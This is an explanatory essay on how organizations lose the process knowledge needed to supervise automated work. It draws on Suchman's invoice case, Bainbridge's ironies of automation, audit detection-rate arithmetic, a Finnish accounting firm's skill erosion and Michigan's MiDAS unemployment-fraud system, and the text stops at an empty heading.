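# Supervising AI-run business processes after the people who understood the work have left

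## What a supervisor needs to know, and what leaves with the workers

Many organizations are handing whole processes, such as bookkeeping, insurance claims, quality control and software maintenance, to automated systems. The people who used to do this work retire, change jobs or fall out of practice. Each process still needs a supervisor, the person or body that answers for it and has the power to correct, stop or change it. A reviewer has the narrower job of judging whether particular outputs are right. Both depend on process knowledge, an understanding of how to do a piece of work, why people do it that way and when the usual way fails. But people mostly gain this knowledge by doing the work, which the automated system now does.

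Paying a supplier's invoice is among the most ordinary business processes. In *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, Suchman (1983) recorded how the accounting office of a large corporation did it on paper in the summer of 1979. Her outline has seven steps. The purchasing department issues an order and sends copies to the supplier, the receiving department and the accounting office. Accounting files its copy. Receiving ticks off the goods as they arrive and sends accounting a record. The supplier's invoice comes in the mail, and a clerk matches it with the order and the receiving record. The clerk checks price, quantity, sales tax and part numbers. If everything agrees, the clerk starts the payment, and all the papers then go into the paid file behind a copy of the check.

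An office received a past-due invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. Its copy of the order was missing. The receiving record showed that all eight items had been delivered, but the paid file held invoices for only items 3 and 8, and the supplier said the past-due bill was the last one. Nobody could find a bill or a payment for items 1, 2, 4 and 5. The clerk and the accounting supervisor went through the files together until the clerk noticed that the invoice for item 8 was a page two, and that its $117 of tax was too much for the three units listed. So there had been a page one covering the other four items, and the office had already paid for them. The supervisor told the clerk to ask the supplier for the lost page and to promise payment for items 6 and 7.

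The seven steps include checking the sales tax, but not using a tax total as evidence of a lost page. The past-due invoice was owed, so a system that paid on receipt would have sent the right amount, but nobody in the office would have known whether it still owed money for four other items. Suchman concluded that procedures specify the intended outcome, and workers have to find out, case by case, how to reach it. She called the study suggestive, which seems right because it covered one episode in one office.

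### Knowledge that people cannot write down

Once the clerk had made her inference about the tax, she could explain it, and someone could have added it to a manual. Her reason for looking twice at that sheet, out of a folder of papers, would be harder to record.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the standard account of this kind of knowledge. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) begins with a cyclist who keeps her balance but cannot say how. While attending to riding, she relies on many small movements and sensations, and she would ride worse if she turned her full attention to them. Polanyi called knowledge tacit to the extent that people cannot say which details they rely on. He found the same structure in intellectual work. Textbooks list the symptoms of diseases, but the lists are useless to medical students until they have learned to apply them at the bedside. A teacher can help, but to the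 extent that learning depends on the student's own intelligent effort, the student discovers something the teacher could not say.

Polanyi did not think such knowledge was permanently inaccessible. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, but the learner must still find the knack of combining them. An organization can therefore lose two kinds of knowledge that look alike. Some process knowledge is merely unwritten, and a few interviews before a worker retires would save it. Tacit knowledge is what people use but cannot fully write down, and people pass it on mainly by working together. The computer scientist Peter Naur similarly argued that the real understanding of a program lies with its programmers and not in its text.

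### Three tasks of supervision

Suchman's case contains all three things that a supervisor may have to do, though the people in it did not separate them.

One of a supervisor's tasks is to detect wrong outputs, such as an odd tax total. To do this, the supervisor must know what a correct output looks like and what errors usually look like, including errors in outputs where every field is filled and every sum adds up.

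A supervisor must also be able to take over when the system fails. This requires more knowledge than detecting a failure, for which it can be enough to recognize that something is wrong. The person taking over must be able to do the work and must know its current state, such as which orders are half paid, which supplier is waiting, and what the office has already promised.

The remaining task is to decide what counts as right when rules or circumstances change, or when the rules do not fit the case. This requires authority and knowledge of the reasons behind the rules. The accounting supervisor was willing to settle the bill while page one was still missing because he knew the records were meant to show a critical stranger, such as an outside auditor, that each payment was warranted. Someone who knew only the seven steps would have had no basis for accepting or rejecting the gap.

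### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of how automation erodes this knowledge is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which draws on process plants and flight decks. It starts with the two jobs that designers leave to a human operator once a machine controls the plant. The operator must monitor whether the automatic system is working and, if it is not, take over or call someone more experienced. Both jobs require skill, but automation has removed the practice that maintained it.

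An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. This loss matters more because operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

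Knowledge also suffers, because people retrieve best what they use often. Bainbridge held that the knowledge an operator needs to invent a response to an unfamiliar fault develops only through use and feedback, and that people taught it in a classroom without practice would understand little of it and remember less. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Monitoring requires skill too. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a paper on the website of the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, paraphrases her as saying that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or for.

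She recommended that operators practise by taking hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, by using a simulator. She added that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's argument about knowledge does not depend on speed, so it still applies to an accounts office. Some of her other points carry over poorly, because a clerk needs no fine motor timing, most invoices can wait a day, and she thought people were impressive problem solvers when they have time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies her argument about knowledge to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and describes the evidence of harm to human oversight as emerging.

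People who know the work may still fail to check it. Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has worked well so far, as when a clerk stops opening the paid file. Bainbridge expected it of any operator whose automatic equipment had run acceptably for a long period. She doubted that making operators keep a log would help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. A clerk with this bias opens the file, sees an invoice that starts at page two, and still accepts the system's conclusion that the record is complete. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, even experts over-rely on AI, especially in matters slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming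 language.

### Who is left

How bad the loss is depends on who remains and what they once knew.

The experts may still be on staff but out of practice. This is skill erosion, in which a person or organization loses a skill through disuse. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, treats it as the cumulative result of many acts of delegation, each of which may have been reasonable. The paper also considers it the simplest loss to repair, in principle, because the organization can bring back the practice, and the easiest to notice, because people do worse on assessments they used to do well on. But it is easy to notice only where skills are assessed, as they are in medical schools. Few accounts departments test whether a clerk can still reconcile an order by hand, and one of the better-documented cases of skill erosion is an accounting firm that could no longer do its own asset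 accounting.

If the experts have left, the organization still has their notes and old files, and perhaps their contact details. It may be able to hire some of them back, but their memories will be fading, for the reasons Bainbridge gave, and they will know the process only as it was when they left.

Successors who never did the work have no earlier skill to revive. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that in many fields people build expertise by repeating narrow tasks, and that these are the tasks most likely to go to AI agents first. Junior staff then miss the experience that builds judgment, and the organization ends up with people who can delegate a task but cannot accurately judge the outcome. They have no past test scores that would show a decline, so this loss can go unnoticed for a long time.

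Finally, the knowledge may survive only with a vendor or inside a model. A vendor's engineers can know exactly how their software matches invoices to orders without knowing why this office once accepted a file with a page missing. A model that learned from the clerks' past decisions might well handle odd cases as they did, even though nobody can state the rule. If the model is asked to explain itself, its explanation is another output that someone has to judge.

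### Overseers who know the work and overseers who know AI

Laws such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act now require human oversight of some AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organization assigns people to the role and trains them. Oversight is effective when it makes harms less likely and less severe, so having an overseer present is not enough.

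Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for a person to oversee an AI system effectively. In handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate behavior and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, well enough that person and system together outperform either one alone. Handover and error detection closely match two of the supervisor's tasks. Deciding what counts as right is not a separate level. It comes in through the goals overseers use to assess risk, and through what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which people review many results over a longer period and then retrain the system or redesign the task.

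The definition does not specify who does the overseeing. Gaube and colleagues mention both experts in the task and people trained specifically to monitor AI. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes domain experts from oversight experts. They notice different problems. Someone who understands AI failures would notice that the share of rejected invoices has halved since March, or that a new supplier's invoices look unlike anything in the system's training data, even without knowing how sales tax works. The same person would probably overlook $117 of tax on three units. An experienced accounts clerk would catch the tax error but might miss a slow drift across ten thousand payments. An organization that replaces its clerks with people trained to monitor AI therefore gains one kind of detection but loses another, and may not have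 kept anyone who can take over.

Supervisors with expertise also need time to use it. Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student answers in their own fields. Participants had a sample solution and 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many went through every test one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were held to design better interfaces, not to count missed errors, but they give some idea of how limited human checking can be.

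### An audit that finds a quarter of the errors

When a reviewer does not know the work, an audit can report too low an error rate. In an invented example, a system pays invoices and a reviewer checks a random sample of 400 payments, of which 16, or 4 percent, are wrong. The reviewer's detection rate, the share of real errors that the reviewer flags, is 25 percent. The audit therefore reports 4 errors, or 1 percent.

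In general,

reported rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

where e is the true error rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly flags. Here e is 0.04, d is 0.25 and f is zero, which gives 0.01. Sample size appears nowhere in the formula. With 4,000 payments and 160 errors the same reviewer would flag 40, again 1 percent. The larger sample only adds precision: a 95 percent confidence interval shrinks from roughly 0.3–2.5 percent to roughly 0.7–1.4 percent, and the true rate of 4 percent lies outside both.

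*AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard of the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of US public companies, separates sampling risk, which falls as the sample grows, from nonsampling risk. Under the wording in force until an amendment takes effect on December 15, 2026, nonsampling risk includes the chance that an auditor fails to recognize misstatements in the documents examined, which would make the procedure ineffective even if the auditor examined every item. The standard adds that planning and supervision can reduce this risk to a negligible level. That is reasonable for an audit firm, which employs many accountants, but a business whose experienced workers have left may no longer have anyone competent to plan and supervise the checks.

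Under this formula, the reported error rate falls when a less skilled reviewer takes over. If an experienced clerk reviews the first sample and catches 12 of the 16 errors, the report gives 3 percent. If a successor catches only 4, it gives 1 percent. Management sees errors fall by two thirds, although the true error rate hasn't changed. False alarms can also hide poor reviewing. A reviewer who finds 4 real errors and wrongly flags 12 correct payments reports the true rate of 4 percent, even though three quarters of the flags are mistaken.

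Anyone who knew the detection rate could correct the figures. One way to estimate the rate is to plant known errors (seeded errors) among verified cases and count how many the reviewer finds. This requires someone who knows the work well enough to invent realistic errors.

### Skills that nobody needs to replace

One objection is that most lost skills are obsolete, and that people have mourned such losses for as long as there has been writing. This objection has considerable merit. *Vignette 1*, a summary of Anderson, Hughes and Sharrock's study of a catering firm, describes workers who could read an invoice's history almost at a glance from its stamps and initials. A payment database makes that skill worthless, and a firm would waste money by paying to preserve it.

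*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects the broader evidence on how tools affect human skill and thinking. Two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. Plato condemned writing for weakening memory, but few people now think literacy diminished human thought. Across 57 studies with over 400,000 older adults, technology use was associated with a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Margondai and colleagues regard the evidence that AI erodes skill as early and contested, and they leave open whether generative AI will break the pattern. It might, because earlier tools took over storage and calculation, while generative AI takes over the composition of thought itself.

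Bainbridge also argued that a person who must approve each of a computer's decisions has "an impossible task" if the company installed the computer because it decides better than people do. She preferred automatic shutdown to keeping an operator on standby when a process is simple and cheap to stop.

However, the calculator studies cover students in classrooms, and the largest body of data covers the risk of cognitive impairment in older adults. Neither directly shows whether workers can still find errors in a process they no longer run. A supervisor needs a skill if detecting errors, taking over the process or deciding what counts as right still depends on it. By that test, supervisors don't need to add columns by hand. They might not need the clerk's inference from the tax total today either, because a payment system could run the same check on every invoice. But somebody would first have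 to think of the check, and in 1979 it took a person who audited invoices for a living to notice that the tax was wrong for the page.

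## An accounting firm that could no longer do its own asset accounting

One Northern European accounting firm adopted software for calculating depreciation in 2008 and withdrew it in 2015. Its accountants then found that they could not do the work themselves, and clients received balance sheets that did not add up. A firm could easily think this skill was safe to give up, because the work is slow and tedious and a computer makes fewer slips.

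Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) based *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* on 25 interviews with 16 people, held between November 2016 and September 2020. They call the firm AccComp and give its staff invented first names. Thirteen of the people interviewed worked at AccComp, two worked for the software vendor, and one worked for the national association of accounting firms. The researchers planned to ask about automation in general, but changed their subject after three experienced accountants mentioned in the first round that they were struggling with fixed assets (the buildings, machinery, cars and other property that a company keeps for years). Rinta-Kahila (2024), in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, describes the software as rule-based, with no machine learning, so it was not AI.

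### The entry that nobody made

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years in which a company uses it. A company may depreciate an asset at different rates in its own accounts and for tax. For example, if a machine costs 100,000, the company might depreciate it by 10,000 a year in its accounts, while the tax rules allow 25 percent of its remaining value each year. In the first year, tax depreciation is 25,000, which is 15,000 more than in the accounts. In the second year, it is 25 percent of 75,000, or 18,750, which is 8,750 more than in the accounts. The total difference after two years is 23,750, which equals the gap between the machine's value in the accounts (80,000) and its value for tax (56,250).

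Over the machine's ten-year life, the total difference after n years is

100,000 × (1 − 0.75ⁿ) − 10,000 × n

The gap between the machine's value in the accounts and its value for tax peaks at about 28,400 after year four. It then shrinks, because from year five the tax depreciation is less than the 10,000 a year charged in the accounts. By the end of year ten the gap has changed sign, because the accounts have written off the whole machine while about 5,600 remains to deduct for tax. Someone has to record these differences every year, for every asset. If nobody does, the accounts and the tax reports stop matching, and a person who looks only at year five is unlikely to work out why.

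The real work was harder than this. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, an earlier paper on the same firm, that Finnish practice also lets a company depreciate an asset in its accounts and leave the tax depreciation "on the shelf" for later, which requires an extra form. The official guidelines require the two sets of figures to match but give little practical advice on how to do this. Some of AccComp's clients were energy companies with very large assets, and the rules changed nearly every year.

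An accountant entered the price of each asset and a depreciation method into the software, which calculated the depreciation, recorded the differences and printed a report in the same layout as the tax form. In 2015 AccComp's management wanted one standard system for all its accounting and replaced both the fixed-asset software and the main accounting system. The new system had no specific functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to manage them in Excel. Nobody recorded the depreciation differences. Amy, one of the accountants, said they hadn't known that the old software recorded them or that anybody needed to.

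Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Some details vary between the two papers. In the 2018 paper, AccComp had used the software since 2005, the accountants noticed the problem themselves, and the differences had gone unrecorded for two years. The 2023 paper draws on more interviews and is probably more reliable, but both give the same order of events.

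AccComp had a chance to prevent the omission. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reported in 2018 that, before the switch, the accountants said which features they wanted in the new system. The company did not take up their requests, and the accountants could not ask for a function they did not know existed. One accountant remembered talk of a "luxury feature" that the company had decided to leave out of the package, which was the function that allocated the differences. The loss of skill had therefore done damage before anyone tried to do the work by hand, because AccComp chose a replacement without knowing what the old system did.

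A missing entry is also harder to find than a wrong one. A reviewer who checked each year's depreciation of the invented machine would find every figure correct. To notice that the 23,750 was missing, the reviewer would have to know that it should be there.

### How the accountants stopped paying attention

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues divide careful work into three kinds of attention, all of which declined at AccComp. Activity awareness means following the steps of a task, either by doing them or by watching how someone or something else does them. Competence maintenance means keeping up with the rules of the field. Output assessment means checking the results before they leave the office.

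The accountants lost track of the steps first, because they had no use for them. Sue, who had been with the firm for 15 years and had done the work by hand, said you could trust the software to do things right even when you did not understand everything. Carol, who headed the unit and knew fixed-asset accounting well, once asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the software's report.

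Keeping up with tax law also came to seem pointless, since the vendor built every change into the program. Amy often stopped listening during internal training. Mary, another accountant, reasoned that when the software "understands" everything, its users do not need to know much. Yet both were legally responsible for the records of many clients. In Finland, misreporting can lead to a higher tax bill for the company and, in extreme cases, a prison sentence for the accountant.

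The accountants sent the software's reports to the tax agency without examining them further. When the agency had a question, Mary copied the answer that the program had prepared. Such questions became rare because the software removed the errors and unclear items that used to prompt them. Talking to the agency had been a routine part of the job, and one of the few times an accountant had to explain a figure to an outsider.

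### Two loops that relieve the work and two that erode skill

To explain the decline, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues drew a causal-loop model, a diagram of which factors raise or lower which others. They adapted a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden". In this pattern, a quick remedy draws attention away from a slower, more lasting one, which then becomes harder to use. For example, a tired person may rely on coffee and neglect sleep.

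The model starts with the burden of the task, meaning its difficulty, uncertainty and the time it takes. Complicated laws and client assets increase this burden. It can be relieved in two ways.

In the mindfulness loop, a burdensome task makes accountants pay attention, which builds the skill that makes the task easier. This loop is slow because learning takes time. In the reliance loop, the burden leads accountants to hand the task to software, and the relief is immediate. They hand over more when the software is reliable and can handle difficult cases. The two loops can run together, since an accountant may rely on a program and still study what it does. Several people at AccComp thought automation should work this way, with accountants using the time saved to analyze the figures more closely.

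Reliance also reinforces the two loops that erode skill. In the individual loop, accountants who see the software succeed year after year become complacent. They pay less attention to the steps, the rules and the results, so their skill declines. They would then find the task more burdensome, which gives them more reason to rely on the software.

In the organizational loop, relying on the software frees staff time and the firm performs better. Managers see the gains and no harm, so they have no business reason to enforce training or test anyone's skill. Staff then pay even less attention. John, the team leader, recalled that all was well as long as they had the software. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues add that strict professional standards can counteract this, as when society expects a hospital to keep its staff competent, but at AccComp that pressure was too weak.

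One link in the individual loop is doubtful. Skill loss is supposed to increase reliance by making the task more burdensome, but the accountants did not feel that burden while the software was running. A simpler explanation, that people stopped practising and forgot, fits those seven years equally well. The feedback becomes visible after 2015, when the accountants found the manual work excruciating and pleaded for automatic functions in the new system. Management refused, saying the accountants themselves should have the skill.

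### Explanations, training and one expert

AccComp and its vendor had taken precautions that seemed sensible. Accountants could press F1 to see how the program handled an item, or extract an Excel form that showed how it had calculated a particular value. The vendor offered training, and AccComp appointed a "key user", an accountant who attended outside courses, kept up with the rules and taught the others.

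The accountants rarely opened the explanations, because they could finish their work without them. John later said they should have used the explanations more. According to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, the explanation function may have encouraged reliance on the program by reassuring people that an explanation was available if they needed one. The function also depended on someone asking, and an accountant who has never heard of depreciation differences will not look up how the program records them.

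AccComp required only the key user to attend outside training. It encouraged the other accountants to go but never assessed what they knew. The sessions covered changes that the software would apply anyway, so nobody needed to practise them, and Bainbridge would have expected the accountants to forget most of what they learned.

Relying on a single expert, the software's key user, saved everyone else's time but left much of the firm's knowledge with one employee. The key user disliked the decision to withdraw the software and left soon afterwards, so AccComp lost the software and the person best placed to do its work at about the same time.

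The firm still had some expertise, since Carol and John had both done fixed-asset accounting by hand. But the managers who chose the new system did not realize how much of the work the old one did, and Carol was surprised by how little her accountants still knew. She had joined the firm only a year or two before the switch, and had little reason to ask as long as the reports were in order.

### Repairing the accounts and relearning the work

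AccComp first asked for help from the vendor whose product it had just dropped. The vendor's consultants traced the missing differences with an Excel model and produced correct tax reports. Donna, an accountant, said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions. By then a client had asked how it could trust AccComp's figures at all.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues regard this dependence as the main organizational harm of skill erosion. As AccComp's accountants stopped keeping up with the law, the vendor's staff tracked it for them and sent the results as updates. The knowledge was still available, but it belonged to another company. A vendor in this position can bargain harder, and its client has less control over its own operations. AccComp was fairly lucky, since the vendor was still in business and willing to sell its help to a former customer.

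The accountants also tried to solve cases themselves. The old program still had an offline interface with the files of long-standing clients, so they could compare its past figures with their new calculations. They copied its forms into Excel and tried to work out the logic behind them. This reverse engineering solved some of the simpler cases. For the rest, they read the software manual, the tax rules and the professional literature, and asked colleagues in other departments. They still took the most difficult cases to the vendor's consultants.

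Managers organized workshops around example cases and sent the accountants to courses at the Chamber of Commerce. This time attendance was compulsory. The accountants wrote manuals for the cases they had learned to handle. One of them, who had previously done mostly basic accounting, now spent most of her time on fixed assets and was unhappy about it.

By mid-2017, roughly two years after the withdrawal, the team's skills were clearly improving. Mary said the whole process had become clearer and she no longer had to keep checking the instructions. Nobody had measured the team's skills in 2008, so it is unknown whether they returned to that level. AccComp later tried to automate some of the repetitive parts of the new system. Carol also changed how the team worked, so that members tried to solve problems among themselves before going to the team leader.

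Much of this recovery relied on knowledge that existed outside AccComp. Laws, textbooks and courses cover asset accounting, and every accounting firm in the country has to do it. A company that no longer knows how its own unusual process works won't find a course that teaches it. Reverse engineering was possible because the software followed fixed rules. With a machine-learning system, staff could still compare old inputs and outputs, but they might not find a rule simple enough to apply to the next case.

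### How much one firm can show

The study has weaknesses, several of which Rinta-Kahila and colleagues acknowledge. They studied the firm after the event and relied on people's memories of up to a decade of work. Nobody tested the accountants' skills before, during or after the years with the software. Only four employees had experienced the loss themselves, although their accounts agreed with one another and with what colleagues said.

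At least one of the four had little skill to lose. The 2018 paper describes an accountant who had not done fixed-asset accounting before the software arrived, evidently Amy, since the same quotation appears under both labels. The 2023 paper counts stunted learning as skill erosion, but forgetting the work and never having learned it differ in practice. Sue could refresh what she had once known, while Amy had to learn much of the manual work for the first time, from colleagues who were still trying to remember it.

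Staff said the software worked correctly throughout. They had stopped checking it, so their account is weak evidence, but the tax agency and the auditors did not complain about its reports either. The program was not quite flawless, since the vendor corrected errors that came to light. The harm began when AccComp stopped using the software. If the firm had kept it, or paid for the "luxury feature", its clients would probably have noticed nothing, so a skeptic could reasonably call the affair a badly specified IT replacement. That explains what triggered the harm, but not why a firm of professional accountants failed to see the gap in advance or why it needed the vendor to close it.

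The case does not show that AccComp was wrong to automate, because neither paper compares the hours saved over seven years with the cost of the repair. According to Rinta-Kahila, the accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks that complacency caught his team off guard. The manager quoted in the 2018 paper was frustrated at losing the program and said that thin profit margins made automation the right approach, but he also thought that returning to manual work had made his team more likely to notice an implausible number.

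To test the model beyond AccComp, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues showed it to four people at two other accounting companies in November 2022 and January 2023. All four considered skill erosion a real problem and thought the model described it well. This is weak support, because the researchers chose them partly for their interest in skill erosion and sent them a summary of the model beforehand. A better test, which the 2018 paper proposes, would compare firms that kept a piece of software with similar firms that gave it up.

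Older studies disagree about whether software erodes the skills of accountants and auditors. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues wrote in 2018 that several studies had found that auditors who used computerized decision aids for a long time knew less about their field or were less able to carry out its tasks. But a study of company-wide planning software found no loss of skill among accountants, and another suggested that workers make up for knowing less about the task by knowing more about the system. The findings may differ because some of these tools only advise on a decision, while others carry out the whole process. AccComp's software did nearly everything, which is also what companies now want from AI agents.

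### Later evidence from accounting and elsewhere

Two of the researchers, Esko Penttinen and Joona Ruissalo, discussed the case again in an interview with Athow (2025), *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating...*. Penttinen called the old software "too perfect" because it gave nobody a reason to worry. AccComp's managers knew the date they would lose that software, but Ruissalo pointed out that users of generative AI may lose a working tool without deciding to, because a prompt that has long given accurate results can stop doing so when the provider replaces the underlying model.

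The two proposed that companies hold regular workshops on unusual cases, let staff train without automation, and occasionally ask them to justify an output. They also announced a further paper on control points, which are checks that require employees to show they understand what the system has done. The AccComp study did not test these proposals. The same five researchers, including Rinta-Kahila and Ruissalo, have also written *Navigating the Challenges of Cognitive Automation*, a teaching case for university courses.

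Recent writing on AI in accounting contains more argument than measurement. Jędrzejka's *The AI paradox* reviews the literature and argues that automating basic tasks disrupts how accountants build expertise. In the trade press, Accounting Today's *AI raising concerns of skill erosion in entry level* reports similar worries among leaders of the profession.

*Skill Development, Maintenance, Erosion, and Revaluation* reports on interviews with 38 knowledge workers in the Netherlands who could use generative AI in their jobs. Some felt less able to work without AI, while others noticed little change, often because they used it selectively and critically. These mixed results are a useful contrast to AccComp, but the study recorded only how people perceived their own skills, and AccComp's accountants would probably have reported no problem in any year up to 2014.

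A randomized trial by the AI company Anthropic avoided this difficulty by testing people. As Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reported in June 2026, 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. The AI group scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent. The gap was especially clear on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer needs. Because the trial covered a single programming task and not years of disuse, its results apply more to people like Amy, who started when the software was already doing the work, than to people like Sue, who had once done it by hand.

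## Michigan's automated fraud decisions on unemployment claims

AccComp learned of its missing entries when clients and the tax agency asked about them. Outsiders also exposed the errors of an automated process in Michigan, most of whom had never worked in that process. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide who had obtained benefits by fraud, penalize them and collect the money. Its fraud decisions followed fixed if-then rules, so they don't show how accurately a modern AI model would judge a claim, but an agency could supervise an AI model just as badly.

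### From a wage report to a seized tax refund

The fullest account of the process is the opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five former claimants, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan issued in December 2020. Claimants reported to the agency every two weeks, but employers reported wages by the quarter, so the agency asked employers to break each quarter's wages down by week. If an employer did not, MiDAS divided the total by 13 and treated the result as the person's wage for every week.

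A federal appeals judge gave an example in a partial dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023). "Mary Doe" draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS spreads those earnings over the quarter at $100 a week, so she appears to have been working in January while claiming to be unemployed. Anyone who drew benefits early in a quarter and found work later in it could appear to have done the same, even though finding work is how a successful claim normally ends.

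Under Michigan law, an overpayment is fraud only if the claimant caused it by an intentional and material misrepresentation. The agency relied on a questionnaire to establish intent. It asked whether claimants had intentionally given false information and why they had felt entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers, three of which led to a finding of fraud even if the claimant denied intent. One was "I needed the money", and the other two stated that someone else had filed or reported for the claimant. The agency also treated a failure to answer as fraud. Claimants who used the agency's website had 10 days to reply, and those who used the mail had 14.

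Many claimants had little reason to expect a questionnaire, because MiDAS reviewed six years of past claims and often wrote to people whose benefits had ended long before. Its emails told them to check their online account but did not mention fraud. When letters came back as undeliverable, the agency kept writing to the same address.

Khadija Cole, one of the five, drew benefits from March to June 2014. On February 12, 2015, MiDAS posted a questionnaire about unreported wages to her online account. She did not answer, and two weeks later the agency found that she had committed fraud. According to the notice, she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from April 5 to June 28, and the agency had overpaid her $362 a week, or $4,706 over 13 weeks. The penalty for overpayments of $500 or more was four times the amount, or $18,824, so she owed $23,530 plus interest of 1 percent a month.

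Cole argued that the identical weekly wages came from averaging. This seems likely, although a fixed salary would look the same. If she was right, the agency had no evidence of which weeks she had worked. She said she first heard of the matter in the summer of 2016, when a statement of debt arrived by mail, but someone had often logged into her account before then. In 2017, during bankruptcy proceedings, she admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency. Her case shows how the agency could base a finding of intentional fraud on a wage total and an unanswered form, but because of her admission, it does not prove that the accusation was false.

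Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS demanded payment and, if none came, intercepted their tax refunds. The agency could then take part of their wages. Between 2014 and 2016, it collected $5,983.71 in this way from Kristen Mendyk, another of the five. She said she had not known of the findings, which had gone to a former address.

### How many findings did not stand

The best-known figure, an error rate of 93 percent, comes from a 2016 review of findings that the software had made on its own. The state reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965 (Michigan Building Trades, 2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed the other findings, including those in which staff had taken part. It published interim results in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and final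 results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Review | Fraud findings reviewed | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, automated findings | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| May 2017, findings with staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, automated findings | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| August 2017, findings with staff involvement | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |

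The two August rows cover 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed about 70 percent of them and said it was refunding $20.8 million.

All of these shares are percentages of fraud findings, not of claims. They measure how often an accusation was wrong. Calculating the false-alarm rate would also require the number of honest claimants whom MiDAS did not flag. A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. According to the agency, most people whose findings it reversed in the final review had received benefits they were not due, but had not intended fraud. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to respond. Those findings lacked evidence, but their reversal does not show that every claimant involved had been honest.

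The number of fully automated findings is also unclear. According to the August figures, 64 percent of the unappealed findings were fully automated, but the District Court cites an agency estimate that only about 14.8 percent of all findings potentially came from "auto-adjudication". The two figures probably use different definitions, since one case could pass through several automated and manual stages.

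### Staff who applied the same rules

Decisions that involved staff were reversed less often, but this is weak evidence that staff improved them, because the cases that reached an investigator may already have been stronger. The 44 percent reversal rate for these decisions is also very high, given that a person had supposedly considered them.

Employees who decided a case used the same logic trees as the software, MiDAS. For each stage of a case, MiDAS recorded either an employee's name or "batch", which meant that the software had moved the case forward by itself. A name could mean that the employee had weighed the evidence, or had only clicked to confirm that no reply had arrived.

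Hyon Pak's file shows how hard it was to tell whether a person or the software had decided a case. In September 2012 he answered three questionnaires, but he ignored two later ones, apparently because he thought they were duplicates. On December 29, 2014, an employee entered his old answers into MiDAS and opened fraud cases against him. About four hours later, "batch" closed them, and the agency posted four findings of fraud that day. An employee later swore that she had decided the cases herself. She said that Pak had not responded to the questions, and that she would have considered his answers if he had. Another employee saw no sign of automated decisions in the file, which the judge called remarkable. The agency eventually reversed the findings.

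The interim review gives reasons for the 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement. In 72 percent, or about 4,950, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. A careful employee could not have corrected such a finding from the file alone, because it did not include the weekly wages. Those had to come from the employer, and the agency complained that employers often did not comply. In another 5 percent, about 340 cases, the agency found that there had been no overpayment, so there could not have been fraud. A reviewer with the time and authority to question the result might have caught many of those, but human review in this system often consisted of carrying out the rules by hand.

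### Who found the errors

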